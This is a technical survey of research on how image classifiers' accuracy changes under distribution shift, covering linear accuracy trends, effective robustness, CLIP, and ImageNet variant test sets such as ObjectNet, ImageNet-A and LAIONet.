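Taori and colleagues found similarly close fits for ImageNet models on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames (r² of 0.95 for both), and a looser one on a second set of video frames (0.83). ImageNet-A was an exception, with a sharp bend in the plot at ResNet-50's accuracy. The dataset was built only from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so weaker models scored close to chance. For stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

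The trend also did not hold on a cancer detection task, in which models classified tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, the hospitals differed mainly in staining and imaging. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation in accuracy but did not remove it.

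In a more controlled example, the team added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise had equal strength in all directions. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the images, with neighbouring pixels tending to change together.

The study's theory predicts this difference. It describes two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift changes the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and also moves them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one that a given classifier relies on, so this movement hardly affects its accuracy. The changes in distance and spread affect every classifier alike, and the result is approximately

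probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy)

If the clouds of data points are stretched more in some directions than in others, adding equally strong noise in every direction changes their shape. Classifiers that rely on different directions then lose different amounts of accuracy, and the linear trend no longer holds. The trend also fails if a model has learned something about the direction of the shift from other data.

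### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better on both test sets, a high score on the new one does not show that a model is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called effective robustness. Let β(x) be the new accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with original accuracy x. They fitted this trend to standard ImageNet models only. The effective robustness of a model f is

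ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(original accuracy of f)

In one of their examples, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the new one, and a second model's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new test set. But the ImageNetV2 line of Recht and colleagues predicts 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second, so the first is 6.4 points above the line and the second is 3.7 points below it.

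A bad model can also have high effective robustness. Suppose a model in the worked example above scores 76% on the original set and 64% on the new one, and someone makes it guess at random on half of the images. With 1,000 classes, guesses are almost never right, so its scores fall to about 38% and 32%. The trend predicts only 25% on the new set for a model that scores 38% on the original, so this worse model has an effective robustness of more than 6 points. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a given model's accuracy on the new set. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

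Of the 204 models in the study, 86 used a technique meant to increase robustness. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on separately collected photographs such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with robustness to artificial damage such as blur and noise (r = 0.24), and was not correlated with robustness to adversarial attacks (r = −0.05).

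Training on much more data was the main exception, but it did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes lay 2.1 points above the trend, and several trained on a billion Instagram images lay 1.5 points above it, but one trained on 300 million of Google's images lay 0.2 points below. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, with as few as 1/32 of the images per class, lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. Effective robustness therefore seems to depend more on the kind of images a network learns from than on how many there are.

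### Classifiers that fail on the same images

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) bases its explanation of the linear trend on the earlier finding that ImageNet classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same images. It does not assign a difficulty to each image.

Suppose three classifiers are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of the original images, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The second classifier then leads the first because of one group of images, 10% of the test set, and the third leads the second because of another 10%. The new accuracies depend on how common each kind of image is in the new test set. If the first classifier is right on 48% of the new images, and images like those in each of the two groups now make up 11%, the three accuracies are 48%, 59% and 70%. Plotted against the original accuracies,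 they lie on a line with a slope of 1.1.

The points leave the line only if the blocks change by very different amounts. In an extreme example from Mania and Sra, the first block grows to 40% and the second disappears, so the new accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. Their explanation therefore also requires the two test sets to be similar enough that such blocks change by similar proportions.

They checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers. In every pair, the weaker classifier was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in about three-quarters of the pairs this figure was below 5%. For every group of three classifiers, they then compared how common each combination of right and wrong answers was in the two test sets, leaving out images on which all three were right or all three were wrong. In 95% of cases, the share in ImageNetV2 was between 1 and 1.25 times the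 original share, give or take half a percentage point.

Neither condition is enough alone. With the full range of changes between the two sets, three classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could be 16 points off a straight line if their errors were independent. If each classifier correctly labeled every image that the weaker ones did, the middle one could be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

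Their result also weakens one argument for the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues. The argument is that a line fits the probits well, which supports the model's normal distributions. That line is never off by more than 1 percentage point, while an ordinary straight line misses at least one of the 66 classifiers by 4.4. But Mania and Sra got an almost equally good fit by joining two straight line segments, without a probit transform. The good probit fit may therefore be weak evidence of how difficulty is distributed.

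Mania and Sra leave open why classifiers are so similar. It could be the shared training data, the similar designs or something else.

### Causes that would produce the same line

A test set can have a serious fault and still produce a close linear fit. Images that every classifier gets right, or every classifier gets wrong, move all the points up or down together and don't affect how straight the line is. Suppose every classifier gets a certain 10% of the images right, and someone replaces those images with mislabeled ones that every classifier is marked wrong on. All scores would fall by 10 points, and the line would stay just as straight.

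The skill-and-difficulty model leads to the same conclusion, since only the mean and spread of the difficulties enter the formulas. The matching bias raises the mean by letting in more doubtful images, but a real change in what people photograph could raise it by the same amount and give the same u and v. When Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the matching bias, the slope fell along with the accuracy drop. Under the model, this should happen whenever a rise in difficulty shrinks, whatever caused the rise.

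Recht and colleagues found a good linear fit between models' accuracy on the original ImageNet test set and their accuracy on each of the three versions of ImageNetV2, including TopImages, on which average accuracy rose. The images for each version were chosen differently, so the linear trend does not depend on one particular way of choosing them.

The line is also weaker evidence about overfitting than its slope in percentage points suggests. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports probit slopes of 0.95 for ImageNetV2 and 0.84 for CIFAR-10.1, so better models lose part of their lead on that scale. Either a wider spread of difficulties in the new test sets or tuning that inflated the best models' scores more than the others' would produce slopes below 1.

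*Accuracy on the Line* includes many networks that nobody chose for their test scores, such as half-trained ones and ones trained on 1% of the data. On a plot of new test accuracy against original test accuracy, the best networks should fall below a line through these unselected ones if tuning had greatly inflated their original scores. Instead, the same line fits both groups. This argument is limited, because the unselected networks often share designs that researchers had developed on the same benchmark.

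*Accuracy on the Line* also provides evidence on whether the new CIFAR-10 images are harder or only different. The study applied networks trained on ImageNet, which includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without further training. These networks had been trained on neither collection, so their training should not favor the original images. They lost less accuracy than networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some. The study concludes that the drop comes partly from training on the original distribution and partly from harder images. This is probably the best available evidence that both explanations are partly right for CIFAR-10, although ImageNet photographs differ from CIFAR-10's tiny thumbnails in many ways.

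Baek and colleagues' main finding can be used as a rough test for wrong labels. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When they plotted this agreement on the new images against agreement on the original ones, they found a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. One can therefore fit the line to agreement on unlabeled images and use it to predict accuracy. Where accuracy followed a line, the average prediction error was at most 2 percentage points. On the cancer and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so users can tell from agreement alone that the prediction may fail.

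| New test set | Slope for accuracy | Intercept for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Intercept for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.972 | −0.274 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.857 | −0.205 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.839 | −0.226 |

For a model with 78% original accuracy, the accuracy line gives 66.3% on ImageNetV2 and the agreement line gives 68.3%. The agreement line therefore predicts a drop of 9.7 points without using the new labels, compared with 11.7 points when the labels are used. If wrong labels were the main cause, the agreement line should have predicted a much smaller drop, because a wrong label does not affect whether two networks agree. This reasoning does not rule out images with several valid classes as a cause, because two networks can disagree on such an image when both are right. The test is only suggestive, since nobody has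 explained why the two lines match. They match only for neural networks, and on CIFAR-10.2 their slopes differ by more than chance would explain.

### Classifiers trained on captioned images from the web

The CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021, depart most clearly from the trend. They learned from 400 million captioned images by matching each image to its own caption among many others. To classify a photograph, they compare it with short texts such as "a photo of a goldfish" and pick the closest, so they need no ImageNet labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that the CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

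CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible reasons separately. The amount of data was an unlikely reason because, in earlier experiments, training on random subsets had moved models along the line, not off it.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of language by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It trained one set of networks on these images with the texts, as in CLIP, and another with the usual class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on new ones. Starting from the text half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on new test sets beyond what the line predicts.

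They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no use of language. They first trained a network on the images alone from about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, and trained the network on those images with the matched classes as ordinary labels. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 37.9% of a CLIP model trained on the full collection, and had similar effective robustness.

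Changing the texts used at test time did no better than mixing a model's answers with random guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with methods that, like CLIP's, learn by matching pairs also gained little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images.

Diverse web images could help by teaching a network more general features, or simply by including pictures much like those in the new test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured similarity with an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar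 to the test image. When a CLIP model is trained on the remaining images, its training data contain no closer match to any test image than ImageNet does.

The largest effect was on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, where deleting 8.3 million similar training images lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the similar images explain only a small part of the advantage.

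On ImageNetV2, close matches made no visible difference. The last column below compares the published scores with the line of Recht and colleagues.

| Training images for CLIP | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Points above the ImageNet line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million | 63.4 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 200 million from LAION | 62.1 | 54.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
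| The same 200 million plus the ImageNet training set | 68.7 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| The same, without images too similar to ImageNetV2 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

The first two models did not train on the ImageNet training set, and they still lose 7 to 8 points. Ordinary classifiers with the same original accuracy lose about 13, perhaps because they learned from photographs collected in the same way as the original test images, which gives them an advantage on that test set. The third row fits this explanation, since adding the ImageNet training set raised accuracy by 6.5 points on the original test set but only 5.5 on ImageNetV2. That comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

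These figures are close to the estimate of Engstrom and colleagues, in which the matching bias accounts for 8.1 points and other causes for 3.6. If the two results measure the same effects, CLIP's remaining drop would come from the harder selection, and the rest would be the loss from unfamiliar photographs. But the similarity could be a coincidence, since images that few workers accept may not be equally hard for CLIP and for ordinary classifiers.

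Copies of test images in the training set do not explain why models have higher accuracy on the original test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in the ImageNet training set for 2.67% of the original test images. Even if PNASNet classifies all of those test images correctly, the duplicates raise its accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Removing close matches still leaves many drawings of other things in LAION, and a network could learn from them how drawings depict things in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore sorted LAION images into natural photographs and "renditions" such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained on 57 million natural photographs alone did much worse on renditions. The study concludes that CLIP had done well on renditions because it had seen many of them in training. This affects the interpretation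 of results on drawings more than results on ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs.

Mania and Sra suggested early on, but had not tested, that CLIP might be less similar to other classifiers in which images it gets right. Their theory allows such a model to deviate from the line even when the two test sets are alike.

### Trends that run the wrong way

The trend can also reverse, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse on the new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the data can cause this when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the error on new data under these conditions. Shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, can also reverse the trend.

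Average accuracy can also rise from one model to another while accuracy on some kinds of picture falls. Suppose 90% of the cow pictures in a new test set show cows on grass and 10% show cows on beaches. One model is right on 80% of the grass pictures and 60% of the beach pictures, so it averages 78%. A second model, which relies more on grass, is right on 90% of the grass pictures and 40% of the beach pictures, so it averages 85%. Its average is 7 points higher, although it recognises far fewer of the cows on beaches. If grass is even more common in the original test set, the second model scores higher there too, and the two models appear to show that better accuracy on the original test set carries over to the new one.

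A plot of overall accuracy cannot show differences between groups, so researchers have to score the groups separately. For satellite images, *Accuracy on the Line* scored each model on the new test set by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. These scores still had a linear relationship with accuracy on the original test set.

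## ImageNet variants that were built to differ

The makers of ImageNetV2 tried to keep everything the same, so when accuracy fell, they could not tell which difference was responsible. Other researchers have built test sets that share ImageNet's classes but differ from it on purpose. The meaning of an accuracy drop on one of these sets depends on how its makers got the images and what else changed along with the intended difference.

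| Test set | How its makers got the images | Intended difference | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Paid workers photographed objects at home | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Object size, clutter, lighting, camera |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that two networks got wrong | Difficulty for those networks | Anything that makes those networks fail |
| ImageNet-R | Web searches for paintings, toys and the like | Style | Shape, background, composition |
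| ImageNet-Sketch | Web searches for drawings | Style | Shape, background, composition |
| ImageNet-C | Damaged copies of the original test images | Noise, blur, weather and similar damage | Nothing |
| LAIONet | Web images chosen by their captions | Way of choosing images | Source, dates, label errors |

Most of the scores below come from studies published between 2019 and 2023, and current models may do much better.

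### ObjectNet

Chairs in ImageNet usually stand upright in rooms where one expects a chair, and a network can learn to rely on that. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to avoid such regularities. They paid 5,982 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker a random room (out of four), camera angle (out of three) and rotation (out of 50), and drew a box on the screen to show how the object should lie. Workers never saw a sample picture, because it might have steered them towards a typical chair.

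The team collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. Almost a quarter of the photographs were of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. On the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, six networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. One of the six, PNASNet, had lost 10.7 points on ImageNetV2. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the scenes with about 95% accuracy, so most of the photographs are recognisable.

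ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than the rooms, angles and rotations that Barbu and colleagues randomized. They gave no instructions about where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the surroundings should be, and they left out objects that are large, fragile, dangerous or fixed to a wall. They also point out that people put photographs on Flickr because they want to share them, which rules out many of the dull or awkward pictures that are plentiful in ObjectNet. All of these differences could also lower accuracy.

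To show that the three factors they controlled matter, Barbu and colleagues broke down a ResNet-152's accuracy by each one. For each class, they ranked the backgrounds by accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over the classes. They did the same for viewpoint and rotation. The gap between the best and worst ranks was about 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. They argue that the scores would have been fairly even if these factors made no difference.

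That argument doesn't account for the effect of the ranking. The 113 classes have about 164 images each, or 41 per background. At the network's average accuracy of 29%, a score based on 41 images has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of four scores will exceed the worst by nearly 15 points on average through chance alone. With three viewpoints, the expected gap is about 10 points. Both gaps are smaller for classes that the network nearly always or nearly never gets right. Background and viewpoint may well matter, but a good part of the published gaps could come from sorting noisy scores.

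The same problem affects the team's observation that accuracy mostly recovers when one keeps only the best-scoring conditions. Choosing conditions by their scores favours those that scored well by chance, much as choosing Flickr images by ten votes favours images that happened to get favourable votes.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained the network's last layer on some ObjectNet images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. With 64 images per class, retraining recovered about half of the drop, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar images. But if the new layer had to choose among 113 classes instead of 1,000, the task also became easier. Retraining the whole network, including its visual features, might have recovered more.

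### Framing, clutter and pose

Borji (2021) argues in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that ObjectNet mixes two tasks, finding an object and naming it. ImageNet pictures mostly show one object from close up, while an ObjectNet picture may show a teapot among other things on a kitchen counter. Borji drew a box around the labeled object in each of the 18,574 images from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran six networks on only the boxed regions.

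In Borji's tests, accuracy on cropped images was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues published for whole images. When he ran the whole images through his own code, he got lower scores than they did, possibly because he didn't average over several altered copies of each image. Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over his own whole-image scores. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

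Framing therefore seems to account for at least a quarter of ObjectNet's drop, and could account for up to two-thirds if the 30-point gain also applied to the published scores. Borji calculates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even then. Cropping doesn't change the object's rotation or the camera angle, so pose could explain some of the remaining gap. Unusual objects, poor light and wrong labels could also contribute, though wrong labels are probably a small factor. Borji found a few while drawing the boxes, and Volkov and colleagues estimate at least 436 errors, or about 2% of these images.

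It is less clear why cropping raised accuracy. Borji blames clutter, but Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered. In the first version of *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji concedes that he had not counted the objects in the pictures. Besides removing other objects, cropping removes the background and makes the target object larger, because the box is enlarged to the network's usual input size. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy, and the experiment does not separate them.

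Cropping may also help on ordinary pictures. In a small experiment by Borji with ten classes from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a network trained and tested on whole images scored 66.9%, while one trained and tested on cropped boxes scored 78.0%. If cropping would also raise accuracy on ImageNet, some of the gain on ObjectNet is unrelated to the difference between the two test sets. Checking this would require cropping the images in both.

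### Images chosen because a network got them wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is usually an image that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The team looked for unaltered photographs that also fool classifiers.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often each kind of confusion could appear, so that no single one, such as mistaking Persian cats for lynxes, would dominate the set. Finally, graduate students picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

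The team started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80 of those. The final set has 7,500 images across all classes.

The two filtering networks score about zero on ImageNet-A because the team deleted every picture those networks classified correctly. They would score the same whether they misclassified one dragonfly picture in ten or one in a thousand. The set therefore can't be used to estimate how often a network fails, and the size of the accuracy drop depends mainly on how strictly the team filtered the pictures.

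Other networks' scores on ImageNet-A are more informative. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. If DenseNet-121's errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have done nearly as well on ImageNet-A as on normal pictures. Its low score fits the finding of Mania and colleagues that classifiers tend to fail on the same images. The team estimated the students' own accuracy at about 90%, so the pictures are not impossible to classify.

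Comparisons are still unfair to models that resemble the filter. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 10% of the downloaded pictures and share half of their errors. If the test keeps only the pictures the first network got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Filtering with the second network reverses the scores, although the two are equally good. This probably contributes to the sharp bend that Taori and colleagues found at ResNet-50's accuracy. A model can gain a lot on ImageNet-A by making different errors from ResNet-50, as well as by making fewer.

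Keeping only the pictures that a network gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. If ten of 1,000 pictures are mislabeled and a classifier is right on 90% of the others, it gets 99 correctly labeled pictures wrong. The filter keeps those 99 and also the ten mislabeled pictures, because the classifier's answers don't match their false labels. About 9% of the remaining 109 pictures are therefore mislabeled, compared with 1% at the start. This made the students' review essential, and any wrong labels they missed would lower the measured accuracy of every good model.

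The set is perhaps most useful as a collection of failures to study. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks tend to predict "hummingbird" when an image contains a feeder, "nail" when it contains wood and "shovel" when it contains snow. One classifier labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These examples suggest that networks rely on the background, but they don't show how much this lowers accuracy on a normal test set.

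### Changes of style and artificial damage

The workers who sorted pictures for ImageNet were told to accept only photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-R from the kinds of images those workers were meant to reject. It contains 30,000 "renditions" of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The researchers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers sort the results, and had graduate students check them again.

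The table compares accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on normal ImageNet images of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Normal images (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| The same, first trained on about ten times as many labeled images | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| The same, trained partly on photographs repainted in the style of artworks | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
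| The same, trained with two other methods of altering images | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Training on the repainted photographs, which have different colours and textures but keep most of their outlines, raised accuracy on renditions by 5.4 points and lowered it by a point on normal images. Networks had apparently relied on textures that renditions lack. But most of the drop remained, and artists change more than texture, for example by giving a cartoon lighthouse a face and drawing it on a blank page.

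ImageNet-Sketch is also made of new images, but they are all drawings, so its change of style is narrower. When the ImageNet-R team reused these drawings, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected class called "pirate ship". Because the two sets share drawings, results on them are not independent. CLIP models seem to do better on both largely because their training data includes many drawings and paintings, so unfamiliar style is a better explanation for the drop in accuracy than difficulty.

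ImageNet-C was designed so that the cause of a drop in accuracy is known. Its makers added noise, blur, snow, fog and other damage to the original test images. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports 15 kinds of damage and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports 19, each at five levels of severity. Every damaged image has an undamaged original with the same object, pose, background and label. If a network is right on the original and wrong on the blurred copy, the blur caused the error. Wrong labels and second objects are equally common in both versions, and the damaged copies need no new crowd votes that could introduce errors.

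Knowing the cause doesn't settle whether the images are harder or only different, since heavy blur makes them harder but a network can get used to light snow. Researchers also disagree about how well tests with artificial damage predict performance on new photographs. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to such damage and robustness on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the general conclusion that artificial tests are a poor guide to real photographs. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that networks that cope well with artificial blur also tend to cope well with real blur. The two results are compatible, because a network that has learned to cope with blur will do better on blurry photographs but not necessarily on ImageNetV2, which is not a blurry test set.

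### Choosing images by caption

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, changed how images were selected to explore what ImageNet would have looked like if people had chosen its pictures by their captions alone.

They started with 400 million captioned images from LAION. An image qualified for a class if its caption contained one of the class's WordNet names and was similar enough in meaning to the class definition. The second condition matters for words with several meanings, such as "puma", which is a name for the cougar but on the web usually means the brand. They measured similarity with CLIP's text encoder and set the threshold as high as they could without losing many classes. They also removed images that qualified for more than one class and images with the class name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

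Networks trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet, and most of the best ones lost at least 10. The drop did not depend much on how the images were selected. It was 10 to 15 points when Shirali and Hardt measured the similarity of captions with another language model, and 7 to 10 points for good networks when they kept only the 50 best-matching images per class.

*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* attributes the drop in accuracy on LAIONet to its more varied images. The paper compares pairs of images within each class using CLIP's numerical summaries of them. LAIONet's images resembled one another less than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the classes. Networks also did worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

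To explain the difference, let X be an image, T its caption, and S = 1 if someone selects it. If the selection looks only at the caption, then

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

When images are selected by caption alone, selection doesn't favour any kind of image among those with the same caption. A photograph captioned "our old kettle" is selected whether it shows the kettle from the side or half hidden behind a toaster. The equation no longer holds once workers look at the image, because they can reject the half-hidden kettle. ImageNet then ends up with mostly typical, easily recognised kettles.

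Shirali and Hardt tested this explanation in three ways.

- They compared the three versions of ImageNetV2. The less agreement a version required, the more varied its images were and the more it resembled LAIONet.
- They examined the recovered Flickr texts of ImageNet's training images. Most texts fit their class, but some fit many other classes better, so the text alone probably didn't get those images into ImageNet.
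- They searched LAION for the captions closest to those texts. The images they found were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes.

The ImageNetV2 comparison is the most convincing because the image source stays the same. By this account, the extra low-frequency images that the matching bias let into ImageNetV2 are more varied, which would be one reason networks lose accuracy on them. But looser voting requirements also let in more images that don't show the object at all, which would also increase variety. The LAION search changed the source as well as the selection, so a different mix of websites could explain its result.

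LAION's makers had already used CLIP to discard images that did not fit their captions, so LAIONet is also not quite a test of choosing by caption alone. Shirali and Hardt argue that LAIONet's images are no harder than ImageNet's because a CLIP model's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two sets. They concede that their use of CLIP to compare captions may favour the CLIP model. LAION's filter could favour it too, since the filter removed many images that CLIP would have got wrong. No person checked the labels, so part of the drop may come from captions that mention an object the picture doesn't show.

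### Labeling the factors and changing one at a time

ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and LAIONet each differ from ImageNet in several ways at once. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier test sets, including ImageNetV2, in which time, camera and location vary together in unspecified ways.

One remedy is to label the differences. Idrissi and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2023 with ImageNet-X. As Shirali and Hardt describe it, people marked 16 types of possible trouble, such as pose, background and lighting. The labels make it possible to check whether a network fails more often on, say, dark pictures. If a network is wrong on 40% of pictures with an unusual pose and 20% of the rest, then a 10-point increase in the share of unusual poses in a new test set would explain a drop in accuracy of about 2 points. That calculation requires the same labels for the new images, and it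 assumes that pose causes the extra errors. If oddly posed objects also tend to be small or half hidden, part of the 2-point drop is due to those factors.

Another remedy is to sort existing photographs into sets that differ in only one recorded property. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with pictures of shop fronts from Google's StreetView. To train networks to recognise 20 kinds of business, they used 200,000 pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each further test set differed from these in only the year, the country or the camera. Error rates roughly doubled on pictures from France. They changed much less on pictures taken with an older camera or in 2017 and 2018, and the team could find no consistent visible sign of either change.

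This is mild evidence that the later upload dates in ImageNetV2 caused little loss of accuracy, though shop fronts are very different from ImageNet classes such as goldfish. The result for France also shows the limits of the method, because country is a single entry in the records, but French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design, among other things.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts photographs of an object by what else is in the picture. It uses Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labeled the objects in each picture, to form 12,868 groups such as "cat with sink" and "dog with bench". It treats two groups as closer the more they overlap, either directly or through other groups.

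Liang and Zou trained networks to tell cats from dogs and tested them on 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. In every training set, the cats were on sofas and beds, but the dogs were moved to settings less and less like the shelf scenes. Accuracy fell from 84% to 61%, 36% and finally 24%. Since the test pictures stayed the same, the entire loss comes from their mismatch with the training pictures. The last two scores are below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because the networks had learned to treat indoor furniture as a sign of a cat.

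### Unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used computer graphics to make images of objects in poses that few photographs show, such as a fire engine on its side. They took detailed 3D models of 17 objects, rotated each one a full circle around one of three axes, and placed it in front of two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one. Only the object's orientation changes within a series of images.

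All 38 networks in the study were less accurate on unusual poses than on upright ones, by an average of 29.5 points and a range of 14.5 to 45.5. Accuracy was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees. The best network was trained on 300 million images in addition to ImageNet, but it still mistook an upended cannon for a harp and a bicycle for a unicycle. Some of its other errors were excusable, such as failing to identify a hammerhead shark when its hammer-shaped head wasn't visible.

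The size of the drop depends partly on how Abbas and Deny chose the objects. They accepted an object only if a ResNet-50 recognised it in more than 90% of its upright images, the reverse of the selection in ImageNet-A. Their rule makes the upright scores unusually high, so there is more accuracy to lose than with ordinary objects.

The effect was much smaller with real photographs. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 images from CO3D, a dataset made by workers who filmed everyday objects while walking around them. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 images of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. These views may lower accuracy less because someone walking around a bench sees its back but not its underside.

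The same networks scored 10.4 points lower on those ImageNetV2 images than on the original ones. Abbas and Deny describe ImageNetV2 as mostly showing objects from the usual side, so pose is unlikely to be the main cause of that loss. Pose remains a strong candidate for the main cause of the loss on ObjectNet, where workers turned objects over.

The rendered images also show why a drop in accuracy may not divide neatly into separate factors, because the effect of an object's pose depends on the background and the network. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, while the best ones did better when the background rotated with it.

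Rotating and resizing objects together lowered accuracy further, by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects. For most networks, Abbas and Deny could predict the combined accuracy by multiplying the two separate accuracies. For example, if a network is right on 70% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones, it should be right on 56% of objects that are both. Rotation lowers accuracy by 30 points if it is counted first (from 100% to 70%), but by only 24 if it is counted after resizing (from 80% to 56%). Both figures are correct, so formal attribution methods need a rule for choosing between them or averaging them.

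### Generated test images

Image generators can produce the pictures a controlled experiment needs, such as a dog on a beach or a plate on grass, so researchers don't have to search for photographs or use a 3D model. But the generator may change more than the researchers requested.

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier was only 2% accurate on them. The team noticed that almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the low accuracy may not have been due to the grass.

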